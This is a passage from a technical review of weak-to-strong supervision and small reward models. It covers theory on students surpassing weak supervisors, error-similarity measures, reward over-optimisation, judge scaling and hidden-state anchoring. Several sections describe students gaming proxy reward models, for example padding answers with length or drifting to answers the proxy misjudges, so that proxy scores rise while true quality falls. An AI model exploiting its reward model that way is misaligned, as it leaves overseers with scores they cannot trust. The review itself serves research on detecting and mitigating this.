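3. The algorithm limits the score $z$ to a small range and replaces it with $ze^z$.
4. A gradient step adjusts the directions of the student's neurons.

The third step matters because the tasks in the analysis give a very faint signal at first. A neuron's alignment with the correct direction is the cosine of the angle between the two. For a typical task, the pull towards the correct direction is proportional to the cube of this alignment. A random direction in 128 dimensions has an alignment of about 0.09, and its cube is about 0.0007. After the transformation, the pull is proportional to the alignment itself, which is 128 times as large as the cube.

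Awano and Suzuki prove that a constant fraction of the target task's neurons align with the correct direction after about $s^{3/2}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. This number depends on $s$, not $d$, so pretraining makes the task easier to learn by narrowing the search. Neurons for other tasks keep nearly all their original alignment if those tasks have more neurons than the target task or count for less in the reward.

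However, the theorem doesn't show the student correcting its supervisor. The student's alignment can fall short of 1 by at least the largest of three quantities: the supervisor's error in predicting the reward, the misalignment of the supervisor's neurons, and the share of inputs from outside the target subspace. The first two are the supervisor's errors, and all three must be small, at most of order $1/\sqrt{s}$. Awano and Suzuki use "surpassing" to mean that the student learns the supervisor's one task while keeping other abilities that the supervisor never had. This is useful for a developer, but it doesn't explain how a student could learn the right preferences from a supervisor that is often wrong about them.

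The result also covers only rewards that are the same for $\theta_k^\top x$ and $-\theta_k^\top x$. A reward that rises with an answer's accuracy doesn't have this symmetry. And the proof covers only the training of the network's first layer. Training the second layer as well might erase what the network learned about the other tasks, because the supervisor's scores contain no information about them.

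All the experiments used artificial data. With 10,000 steps of weak supervision, the target neurons that started with enough alignment reached an alignment of about 0.95, while neurons for a related task stayed at about 1.0. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network on correct rewards for the target task. After 20 million steps, its target neurons still hadn't converged, and the related-task neurons had drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction, losing what they had learned in pretraining.

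That comparison makes weak supervision look better than it should. The network with correct rewards trained on inputs from all 1,024 dimensions and without the score transformation, so it had neither of the advantages that made weak supervision fast. Awano and Suzuki acknowledge that other algorithms could probably avoid the forgetting. A fairer test would give both networks the same inputs and transformation, and vary only the source of the rewards.

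Burns and colleagues got their best preference results by first training the student on chatbot replies. Awano and Suzuki suggest that this stage concentrates the student's inputs on the relevant subspace, which would let it learn the target direction more accurately. They add that it might also pull neurons for other tasks towards that subspace and make forgetting more likely.

### When supervisor and student know different things

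In the accounts so far, the student already has everything it needs, but a supervisor may also know things the student doesn't. If a supervisor and a student are each right on 70 per cent of questions and make the same mistakes, neither can correct the other, but if their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right on 91 per cent of questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap. They compare $c_{\text{obs}}$, the models' average probability of giving the same answer, with $c_{\text{exp}}$, the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

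$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The correction is needed because accurate models often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. On yes/no questions, two models that are each 90 per cent accurate and make independent errors agree 82 per cent of the time. If two models with the same accuracy agree 91 per cent of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.5.

The researchers measured this similarity before training, then trained three students of 7 to 9 billion parameters under each of four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion. They used 15 language classification tasks and Burns and colleagues' confidence loss. Students improved more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors, and the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85. It weakened to −0.35 when the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, so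 similarity accounts for about 12 per cent of the remaining variation in improvement. Goel and colleagues say they haven't established causation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

Goel and colleagues then looked at which questions the students got right. When the supervisor was wrong and the strong ceiling was right, the student was right 71.9 per cent of the time, so it kept most of its knowledge despite training on bad labels. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling was wrong, the student was right 42.2 per cent of the time. They attribute the second figure to knowledge from the supervisor. But a student can differ from the ceiling for other reasons, including chance in training, and a guess on a yes/no question is right half the time. Training a second strong model on the correct labels would show how many of these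 questions it gets right without the supervisor.

The averages also suggest that the usual ceiling may be too low. Students started at 75.1 per cent accuracy and reached 82.5 after training, compared with 79.2 for the supervisors and 86.3 for models trained on correct labels, which is the usual ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) from these averages is 0.46. A student that was right whenever either its supervisor or the model trained on correct labels was right would reach 89.2 per cent, and using that figure as the ceiling lowers the PGR to 0.33. No known method could reach this higher ceiling, because doing so requires knowing which model to trust on each question.

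Goel and colleagues found that when language models judged other models' written answers, they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A weak supervisor might therefore prefer an answer because it contains a mistake the supervisor would make itself. The researchers also found that models' mistakes tend to become more similar as the models become more capable. If this continues, future supervisors may have less to add to what their students know.

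The analysis of delta learning also depends on how mistakes overlap, but the overlap that helps is between two weak teachers, because subtracting one from the other removes their shared errors.

### Would a strong enough student copy anyway?

*Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a November 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, argues more generally that weak-to-strong learning must fail at some point as the student becomes more capable relative to its supervisor. A Bayesian learner starts with a range of hypotheses and gives more weight to those that predict the data well. If the strong model's hypotheses include an accurate description of the weak model, then with enough weak labels that description should receive the most weight.

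The post compares a student that avoids learning its supervisor's mistakes to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn the typos and will read most of them as though an editor had corrected them. The misfit theorem describes a similar situation, and neither argument helps when the student can represent the mistakes.

Representing a weak model can be harder than it seems, though. Suppose 90 per cent of the supervisor's samples show good behaviour and 10 per cent show bad. A student that can represent only consistently good or consistently bad behaviour will learn good behaviour, because that fits most of the data. A more capable student can represent the mixture and will learn to reproduce it. The author offered this example after a reader questioned an earlier one about coin flips.

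When a student learns the supervisor's mixture of correct and incorrect labels, the harm depends on how the student is used. If the supervisor errs at random on 10 per cent of its labels, a reward model that learns the mixture gives the better answer a 90 per cent chance of winning, so it still ranks that answer first every time. But a chat model that imitates text from a supervisor with the same error rate would behave badly in 10 per cent of its answers.

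The best reply to the Bayesian objection is EleutherAI's. Its researchers accept that the data provide stronger evidence for the weak model's rules of thumb than for the truth, but suggest that pretraining gives the student a much higher prior probability on the truth. Let $g$ be the average evidence that each label provides for copying over the truth, measured as a log ratio of probabilities. After $n$ labels,

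$$\log\frac{P(\text{truth}\mid\text{labels})}{P(\text{copying}\mid\text{labels})}=\log\frac{P(\text{truth})}{P(\text{copying})}-n\,g.$$

If the supervisor's errors are random, no rule can predict them, so $g$ is zero and the student's initial preference for the truth survives. If the errors have a pattern, that preference only delays the student from copying them. For example, if the student starts out favouring the truth by a million to one, and each label makes copying 1 per cent more likely relative to the truth, the odds are even after about 1,400 labels. A typical preference dataset has tens of thousands. The starting odds and the 1 per cent are invented, and neural networks are not exact Bayesian learners, but the calculation fits Burns and colleagues' observation that students' agreement with people often rose early in training and then fell.

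The forum post proposes making each additional weak label count for less, so that the labels' combined evidence never exceeds a fixed amount. If all the labels together could favour copying by at most a thousand to one, the student in the example would still favour the truth by a thousand to one at the end. The author admits that the formal details are unfinished. This limit would also restrict how much correct information the student gets from the labels, and the post doesn't explain how to choose the limit without knowing how reliable the supervisor is.

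The reply also relies on pretraining to supply the preference for the truth. According to the post, the student's performance therefore can't rise much above the best examples in its pretraining data, which in many fields means the best human work, unless the network generalises beyond them for some other reason.

### Testing the theory on preference data

Researchers could test the predictions of these accounts on existing preference datasets. HH-RLHF is a difficult place to start because its labels are noisy, and Anthropic's chat-preference data may be more suitable.

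If the supervisor's errors behave like random noise, a student trained on its labels should keep approaching the strong ceiling as the number of labelled pairs grows. Researchers could test this by comparing that student with one trained on human labels flipped at random at the supervisor's error rate. If the student trained on flipped labels keeps improving while the weakly supervised student levels off, the supervisor's errors probably have a pattern that the weakly supervised student has learned. The test needs a wide range of dataset sizes, because weak labels can look better than randomly flipped ones on a small dataset just because their errors fall mainly on pairs whose responses are similar in quality.

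The misfit theorem applies only if the student can represent human preferences. Researchers could check this by freezing the student's network, training an output layer on human labels and measuring the remaining error on new pairs. If that error is small, they could retrain the layer on weak labels with the reverse KL loss and test whether the student's gain is at least as large as the misfit. If flexibility lets students copy the weak model's mistakes, training the whole network should reduce both the misfit and the gain.

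To test whether a student gains more from a supervisor whose knowledge differs from its own, researchers could choose several supervisors that agree with people equally often but come from different model families. If so, the supervisors least similar to the untrained student should produce the largest gains. Matching the supervisors' accuracy in advance would give better evidence than adjusting for it afterwards, as Goel and colleagues had to.

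The Bayesian reply predicts that, before any training on weak labels, the student already leans towards the answer people prefer in many of the pairs the supervisor labels wrongly. It also predicts that students that lean more strongly can train for longer before their accuracy falls. Where the student has no such leaning, as may have happened in Anthropic's test on Claude Sonnet 4, stopping training early won't help it correct those labels.

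## Small reward models in reinforcement learning

In most of the experiments so far, a weak supervisor labelled a fixed set of answers and the student then trained on the labels. In reinforcement learning, the student writes new answers throughout training and a reward model scores each one. This feedback covers the answers the student gives, including mistakes that are missing from a fixed set. It also gives the student more chances to exploit the reward model's errors.

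### InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model

In 2022, OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a student 29 times its size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters on answers written by people. They then trained the reward model on human rankings of four to nine answers per prompt, and used this one reward model to train all three students with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO.

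A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted the rankings better, but its training was less stable. This mattered because the researchers also used the reward model to build PPO's value function, which predicts how much reward an answer will earn. Running a reward model and value function of that size would also have required far more computation. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained reliably and produced equally strong students.

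Human labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3 per cent of comparisons. They still preferred InstructGPT in 71 ± 4 per cent when GPT-3 had a prompt that showed it how to follow instructions.

This shows that a small reward model can work in a real product, but not how much its size matters. InstructGPT, unlike GPT-3, was also trained on human-written answers, so the win rates reflect both kinds of training. Isolating the effect of size would require training several copies of one student, each with a reward model of a different size. Ouyang and colleagues give no figures for their preliminary comparison.

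The reward model was also stronger than its size suggests. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 69.6 per cent of the choices made by labellers whose data they had not been trained on, while two labellers agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. InstructGPT is therefore good evidence that a small model can pass on human preferences with little compute, but it provides little evidence about supervisors whose judgement is much worse than a person's.

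### Where the true reward peaks

Gao and colleagues also used the InstructGPT reward model as the gold reward model in their experiments, treating its scores as the true reward. Their proxy reward models had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and they used each one to train a 1.2-billion-parameter student.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the student and its starting point. During reinforcement learning, the true reward closely followed

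$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty in DPO. The reward is measured from the starting model's average. Setting the derivative, $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, to zero gives the distance at which the true reward peaks and its value there:

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}, \qquad R(d^*)=\beta d^*.$$

The table works this out for invented values, with $\alpha=0.5$ throughout.

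| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True reward, $\beta=0.20$ | True reward, $\beta=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 4.5 | 20 | **0.90** | 1.23 |
| 8.0 | 64 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 0.34 | **1.55** |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.00 | 1.52 |

With $\beta=0.20$, a student has lost a quarter of its peak gain by a distance of 8 and all of it by 12.2, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. Lowering $\beta$ by a quarter moves the peak to more than twice the distance and raises it by over 70 per cent. Larger proxies had a similar effect in the experiments, where $\alpha$ was almost the same for every size and $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew.

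The researchers found a related formula, $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$, for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the student writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", with a true reward of 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the true reward fell to −0.34. Results from single prompts are noisy. From 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about potholes that the gold model rated above the sponge, which also shows that the gold model can be wrong.

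Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, and the proxy may go on rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Random errors alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better, so the noise halves the gain but never turns it into a loss.

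Training the 12-million-parameter proxy on more comparisons also produced higher true rewards and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but using 8,000 different ones did. Weak evidence suggested that proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust, whatever their size. If so, a developer could make up for a reward model's small size with better data.

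Training on fixed preference pairs doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward. Because DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely, a student trained on fixed pairs can drift towards unscored answers. With continuing feedback, the reward model scores these answers, but may do so wrongly.

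### Changing the size of the reward model and the student

Gao and colleagues tested whether a more capable student exploits a small reward model faster. They trained students of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter proxy, 500 times smaller than the larger student. The true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both students, and the gap between the proxy's score and the true reward was nearly the same. The larger student gained less, but it had started from a higher level. This is encouraging for weak supervision, but two students are not enough to establish a trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier work in which more capable agents often earned higher proxy rewards but lower true rewards.

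Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied the sizes of both the student and the judge more widely. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and it was right 79 per cent of the time. They then trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its choices. In each training step, the student wrote two short stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and DPO updated the student. This method, called online DPO, uses fresh pairs from the student throughout training, but the judge stays fixed.

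Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned before giving one. The table gives the average gold rating of each student's five best snapshots, on the Elo scale used in chess.

| Student | Judge | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | 1326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 1437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 1402 |

With verdict-only judges, replacing a 4B judge with a 14B one raised the 4B student's rating by 163 points, which corresponds to winning about 72 per cent of comparisons with the 4B student trained by the smaller judge. The 8B student with the 4B judge had the highest rating, doing at least as well as the 4B student with the 14B judge. Some of the 8B student's advantage probably existed before training, since larger models tend to write better.

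The result reversed with reasoning judges. The 8B student did worse with a 4B judge than the 4B student did with an 8B judge. The 8B student peaked at around step 130 and then declined, while the 4B student with a 4B judge peaked at around step 320. Between that later peak and step 460, this 4B student's rating from its 4B judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, but its gold rating fell from 803 to 502 (on a different scale from the table's).

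Reasoning judges were more accurate than verdict-only judges of the same size on the fixed test set, but they trained the worse student in seven of eight comparisons. More training also raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2 to 82.3 per cent, but the later version trained a worse student than the earlier one.

People might not agree with these rankings. The gold evaluator was a verdict-only Qwen3 model, so it may have shared quirks with the verdict-only judges. When a different Qwen3 model compared stories from the two kinds of student, it chose the verdict-only student's story in just 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94 per cent of the best verdict-only student's stories began with the same line. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not have caused the difference. Each result comes from a single training run.

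*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that bigger reward models helped, using a 7-billion-parameter student and reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest produced the best Arena-Hard scores after controlling for style, and about 3 per cent higher accuracy than the smallest on the AIME 2025 maths competition. With the smallest, the student tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. None of the reward models was smaller than the student, so the experiment shows only what a developer might lose by choosing a small one.

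### Small reward models with high benchmark scores

By 2025, small reward models could match much larger ones on benchmarks. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million preference pairs. The 0.6-billion-parameter model averaged 70.9 across seven benchmarks, compared with 71.6 for a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama-3.1-Nemotron series. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2, compared with 73.8 for the best 70-billion-parameter model in the comparison.

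Better data made this possible. People checked a small set of preference pairs under strict rules, and several strong language models labelled similar pairs, using the human decisions as examples. The process focused on pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. Later, reward models helped filter tens of millions more pairs automatically. The resulting models are small, but they mostly pass on the judgement of people and much stronger models.

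Benchmark accuracy predicts a reward model's performance better in some uses than in others. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. The researchers also had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the chat model that Geng and colleagues also started from. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

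The relationship was much weaker when the researchers used 17 reward models to train the same chat model with PPO. The student averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training and 60.3 after DPO on the Tülu 3 preference data. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse students, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced students of about the same quality, close to the DPO model's. The relationship probably weakened because PPO moves the student towards answers the benchmark doesn't cover, whereas choosing among 16 answers leaves the student unchanged.

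The reward model's origin mattered more. Results dropped sharply when it was built from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tülu model, even if it had a high benchmark score. Both lines descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model, so the reward model and the student needed similar later training as well as a shared base. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

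This complicates the choice of a small reward model. Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter model scores 61.3 on RewardBench 2, well within the range where higher scores made no difference. But it descends from Qwen3, and Malik and colleagues' results suggest it could be a poor teacher for a Tülu student. They didn't test this combination, because they used only reward models with the student's tokeniser. The InstructGPT and story-writing experiments avoided the problem by using one model family throughout. A developer could do the same by training a small reward model from the student's family on the Skywork data.

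Other studies also found that no single score identifies the best teacher. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse students among the top reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that the best reward model depended on which student it trained. One 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model gave the students' answers the most widely spread scores, so students trained with it raised their proxy rewards fastest. Their true rewards did not rise as much because the reward model was inaccurate.

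### Safeguards with measured support

Stopping early can preserve a student's peak performance. In the story-writing example, stopping at step 320 would have left the student with a gold rating of 803 instead of 502. But the judge's ratings were still rising, so only an outside measure could have shown when to stop. A developer therefore needs some trusted judgements during training, even if a small model supplies all the rewards.

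The usual penalty for straying from the reference model is only a partial safeguard. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. The student stopped sooner, but its true reward at any given distance from the reference model was no higher. A strong penalty can also prevent useful learning. When Raychev and colleagues reduced the DPO penalty from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122.

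Ensembles make it harder to exploit one reward model's quirks. Suppose three reward models score an answer 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Their average is 0.4, but a cautious developer could use the lowest score, 0.1, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found no over-optimisation with either cautious rule in best-of-$n$ sampling, whereas averaging did not prevent it when 25 per cent of the labels were wrong. In PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. Three separate models take more compute to run, but *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) got similar true rewards from a single network with three output layers. But an ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members share, and models trained on one weak supervisor's labels are likely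 to share many.

Another option is to label the student's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that if training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with fresh labels for each, the true reward rises by $\beta d\log k$. In the example with $\beta=0.20$, splitting a distance of 8 into four stages raises the true reward from 0.67 to 2.89. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that each new reward model is as robust as the last and that the distances add up.

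*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF. The most robust approach was to pool the preference data from every round and restart the student from its supervised fine-tuned version each time. Reward models with 160 million parameters consistently did better than those with 70 million, even with fresh labels.

Fresh labels also have to come from a better judge than the reward model being corrected. In Gao and colleagues' analysis, the gold model provides them. For InstructGPT, people ranked some answers from students already trained with PPO. If a weak supervisor labels the new answers, the retrained reward model will learn any mistakes in those labels.

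## Whether the gains carry over to other preference data

Developers who train a reward model on weak labels usually want it to judge answers from other sources too. Most weak-to-strong studies test the student on held-out pairs from its own training dataset, so they can't show whether it has learned what people prefer in general or only patterns specific to that dataset. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, published by Khoi Le, Tri Cao and colleagues in May 2026, tested this directly. On average, its students ranked pairs from a new dataset about 6 points less accurately than a strong model trained on that dataset's correct labels. But most of this loss also occurred without weak supervision, and the students still beat their supervisors on almost every new dataset.

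### Six datasets and three measures

Le and colleagues used three datasets about helpfulness (HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and the helpful part of HH-RLHF, which they call Anthropic Helpful) and three about harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF, RAIL and the harmless part of HH-RLHF). The helpfulness datasets differ in answer length and in how the preferences were collected. Chosen answers average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. For Anthropic Helpful, people simply chose between answers, while for HelpSteer3 they graded how much better one answer was. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4.

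For each dataset, the researchers split the training pairs between supervisor and student, as Burns and colleagues had. A 1B Llama model supervised an 8B one, and a 1.7B Qwen3 model supervised an 8B one. The researchers tested each student on its source dataset and on the other two in the same category, whose data they had not used in training. This gave 12 in-distribution tests and 24 out-of-distribution tests for each training method. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

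Let $A_w(S,T)$ be the accuracy on dataset $T$ of a supervisor trained on dataset $S$, and $A_m(S,T)$ the accuracy of its student. The study uses three measures:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{WRG}(S)&=A_m(S,S)-A_w(S,S),\\ \mathrm{AOG}(S,T)&=A_m(S,T)-A_w(S,T),\\ \mathrm{NTS}(S,T)&=\mathrm{AOG}(S,T)-\max\big(0,\,-\mathrm{WRG}(S)\big).\end{aligned}$$

The weak-to-strong raw gain (WRG) is how much the student outperforms its supervisor on the source dataset, and the absolute out-of-distribution gain (AOG) is how much it outperforms its supervisor on a new dataset. The net transfer score (NTS) is the AOG minus any loss on the source dataset.

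The penalty can change which method looks best. In SEAM, an earlier method, the strong model writes reasons based on general principles and the weak model then picks the label. A Llama student trained this way on HelpSteer3 beat its supervisor by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but trailed it by 15.67 on HelpSteer3, for an NTS of −5.72. A developer who cared only about the new data would still have preferred this student, because its 62.9 per cent accuracy on Anthropic Helpful was the highest of any Llama model trained on HelpSteer3.

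All three measures compare the student with its supervisor, so a student can also score well because the supervisor did badly. In the same example, the supervisor was right on only 53.0 per cent of Anthropic Helpful pairs, little better than guessing.

### How much accuracy the students lost

The table gives accuracies for some of the tests. "Plain" students trained on the weak labels alone, and "anchored" students trained with the researchers' method. The last column gives the accuracy of a strong model trained on the source dataset's correct labels.

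| Models, training data → test data | Supervisor | Plain student | Anchored student | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 → HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 77.6 | 79.3 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 53.0 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama, Anthropic Harmless → RAIL | 88.5 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful → HelpSteer3 | 61.6 | 67.2 | 70.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 → HelpSteer3 | 75.7 | 72.7 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
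| Qwen, HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 59.4 | 59.4 | 56.8 | 58.4 |

The plain Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 fell furthest short of the score that was possible. On Anthropic Helpful, it scored 18.2 points less than a Llama model of the same size trained on that dataset's correct labels, which scored 72.6. A model trained on HelpSteer3's correct labels scored only 61.0, so 11.7 of the missing points came from the change of dataset and the rest from the weak labels.

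Le and colleagues split the accuracy loss in the same way for all 24 out-of-distribution tests. On average, the change of dataset lowered accuracy by 5.22 points, and weak labels lowered it by another 1.15 for plain students. In nine of the tests, the plain student was more accurate than the model trained on correct labels. Reward models trained on a single dataset generalize poorly to other datasets, and weak labels make this only slightly worse.

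In the accuracy table, plain students' lead over their supervisors appears larger on new data, averaging 2.4 points compared with 1.2 on the source datasets. Plain students beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 out-of-distribution tests, tied in one and lost the other by 0.04 points. The study's title therefore describes the students' absolute accuracy better than their improvement over their supervisors.

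Burns and colleagues' confidence loss didn't solve the problem. It raised the Llama student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.0%, but the student was still 2.1 points behind its supervisor on HelpSteer3. Across all 24 tests, students trained with the confidence loss were 6.27 points behind models trained on the new dataset's correct labels, and students trained without it were 6.37 points behind.

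Differences this small could easily be noise. Standard deviations between seeds were as high as 0.77 points, and they don't include the uncertainty from small test sets. HelpSteer3's test set has 915 pairs, so an accuracy of 76 per cent has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

### Anchoring the student's representations

Le and colleagues suspect that the pretrained student already represents features useful for judging many kinds of answer, and that training on one dataset replaces them with ones specific to that dataset. They therefore penalise changes in the student's hidden states, the lists of numbers a language model computes for each token. They keep a frozen copy of the student from before training and run both models on the same answers.

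Let $h_t$ be the student's final-layer hidden state at token $t$ of an answer, and $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ the frozen copy's. If the answer has $n$ tokens and each hidden state has $d$ numbers, the distance between the two models is

$$D(x,y)=\frac{1}{nd}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big\|h_t-h_t^{\text{ref}}\big\|^2.$$

For a pair of answers $y_a$ and $y_b$, the loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}}+\lambda\big(D(x,y_a)+D(x,y_b)\big),$$

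where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}}$ is the usual cross-entropy with the weak label. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.0001. If every number in the hidden states moved by 2, each distance would be 4 and the penalty 0.0008, while a student that gives both answers an even chance has a cross-entropy of 0.69. The student can therefore move a fair distance cheaply, but the price rises with the square of the distance. Anchoring added about 14 per cent to training time in a typical run and nothing to the cost of using the finished model.

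On average, anchored students were about 1.1 points more accurate than plain ones on their source datasets and 0.9 points more accurate on the others. They were also better at picking the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts, which is closer to how developers use reward models. Anchoring raised the success rate on this task by an average of 2.2 points across three Llama students, each trained on a different dataset. The student trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best answer 48.9 per cent of the time with anchoring and 45.2 per cent without it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

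The paper's headline result is that anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with the other three methods. The 60 comparisons count the out-of-distribution results twice, with and without the penalty for losses on the source data, so they aren't independent. Anchoring was best or tied in 10 of the 12 in-distribution comparisons, 13 of the 24 for AOG and 18 of the 24 for NTS. The paper's summary and accuracy tables differ slightly on seven of the anchored students' 36 gains. By the accuracy table, anchoring came first in 11 of the 24 out-of-distribution tests.

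One of the 41 results counted as successes was a failure. On Anthropic Helpful, the anchored Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8 per cent, 2.6 points below its supervisor and the lowest of the four methods. It still had the best NTS because the other three students had lost accuracy on HelpSteer3. Changing the penalty's strength or the layer it applied to didn't raise the student's score above its supervisor's.

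In this case, the strong model trained on HelpSteer3's correct labels also did worse than the small supervisor (58.4 per cent against 59.4), so weak labels can't be the main cause. The student trained with SEAM on HelpSteer3's prompts and answers scored 67.6 per cent, so an 8B Qwen model can evidently learn from them to judge Anthropic Helpful better than it did when trained on HelpSteer3's own labels.

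Anchored students also came very close to the models trained on correct labels, scoring 0.1 points higher on the source datasets and 0.2 points lower on the others. This comparison favours the students, because the researchers didn't anchor the models trained on correct labels.

Anchoring might also help when the labels are correct. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) proposed a related remedy for ordinary reward models. It keeps the model's original text-generating output layer and trains it alongside the new reward output, because a randomly initialised output can distort what the model learned in pretraining. Applying anchoring to the ceiling model, which is trained on correct labels, would show how much of the improvement is specific to weak labels.

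### Is drift the cause?

Measurements of the hidden states partly support the explanation. In Llama students trained on HelpSteer3, the middle and final layers changed most, and anchoring generally reduced the change. But the students that changed least didn't transfer best. The Llama student stayed closer to the original model with $\lambda$ at 0.01 than at 0.0001, but scored lower on Anthropic Helpful (58.2 per cent, compared with 61.2). Le and colleagues reasonably conclude that a student needs some freedom to adapt, so the amount of drift alone doesn't predict which student will transfer well. The weakest penalty they tried worked best, so an even weaker one might work better.

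They also tested whether anchoring preserved useful information. They froze three Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and trained a linear probe on each with correct HelpSteer3 labels. The anchored student's probe was more accurate than the plain student's, by 4.9 points on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 points on UltraFeedback. Probe accuracy is better evidence than distance because it concerns information about preferences. However, on HelpSteer3 each probe was less accurate than its own student, by 4.7 points for the plain student and 2.4 for the anchored one. A reward model's output is normally a linear function of the same final layer that the probes read, so the probes probably missed some of the information in that layer.

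Other ways of holding the student back also helped. These are the gains over the supervisor for the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3:

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Fewer trainable parameters | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Penalty on changes to parameters | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Anchoring | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

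Anchoring had the best overall balance, but a penalty on the model's parameters did better on UltraFeedback. The results are good evidence that restraint helps this student, but weaker evidence that drifting hidden states cause the damage. With Qwen, early stopping and training fewer parameters mostly made results worse.

The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that drift is the only cause. Their datasets differ in prompts, answers and labelling rules. If HelpSteer3's raters value thorough answers and Anthropic's crowd workers prefer short ones, a student that learns HelpSteer3's preferences perfectly can lose accuracy on Anthropic's data. Asking one group of raters to label pairs from all three helpfulness datasets would separate the effect of different preferences from the effect of different prompts and answers.

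### Combining several supervisors

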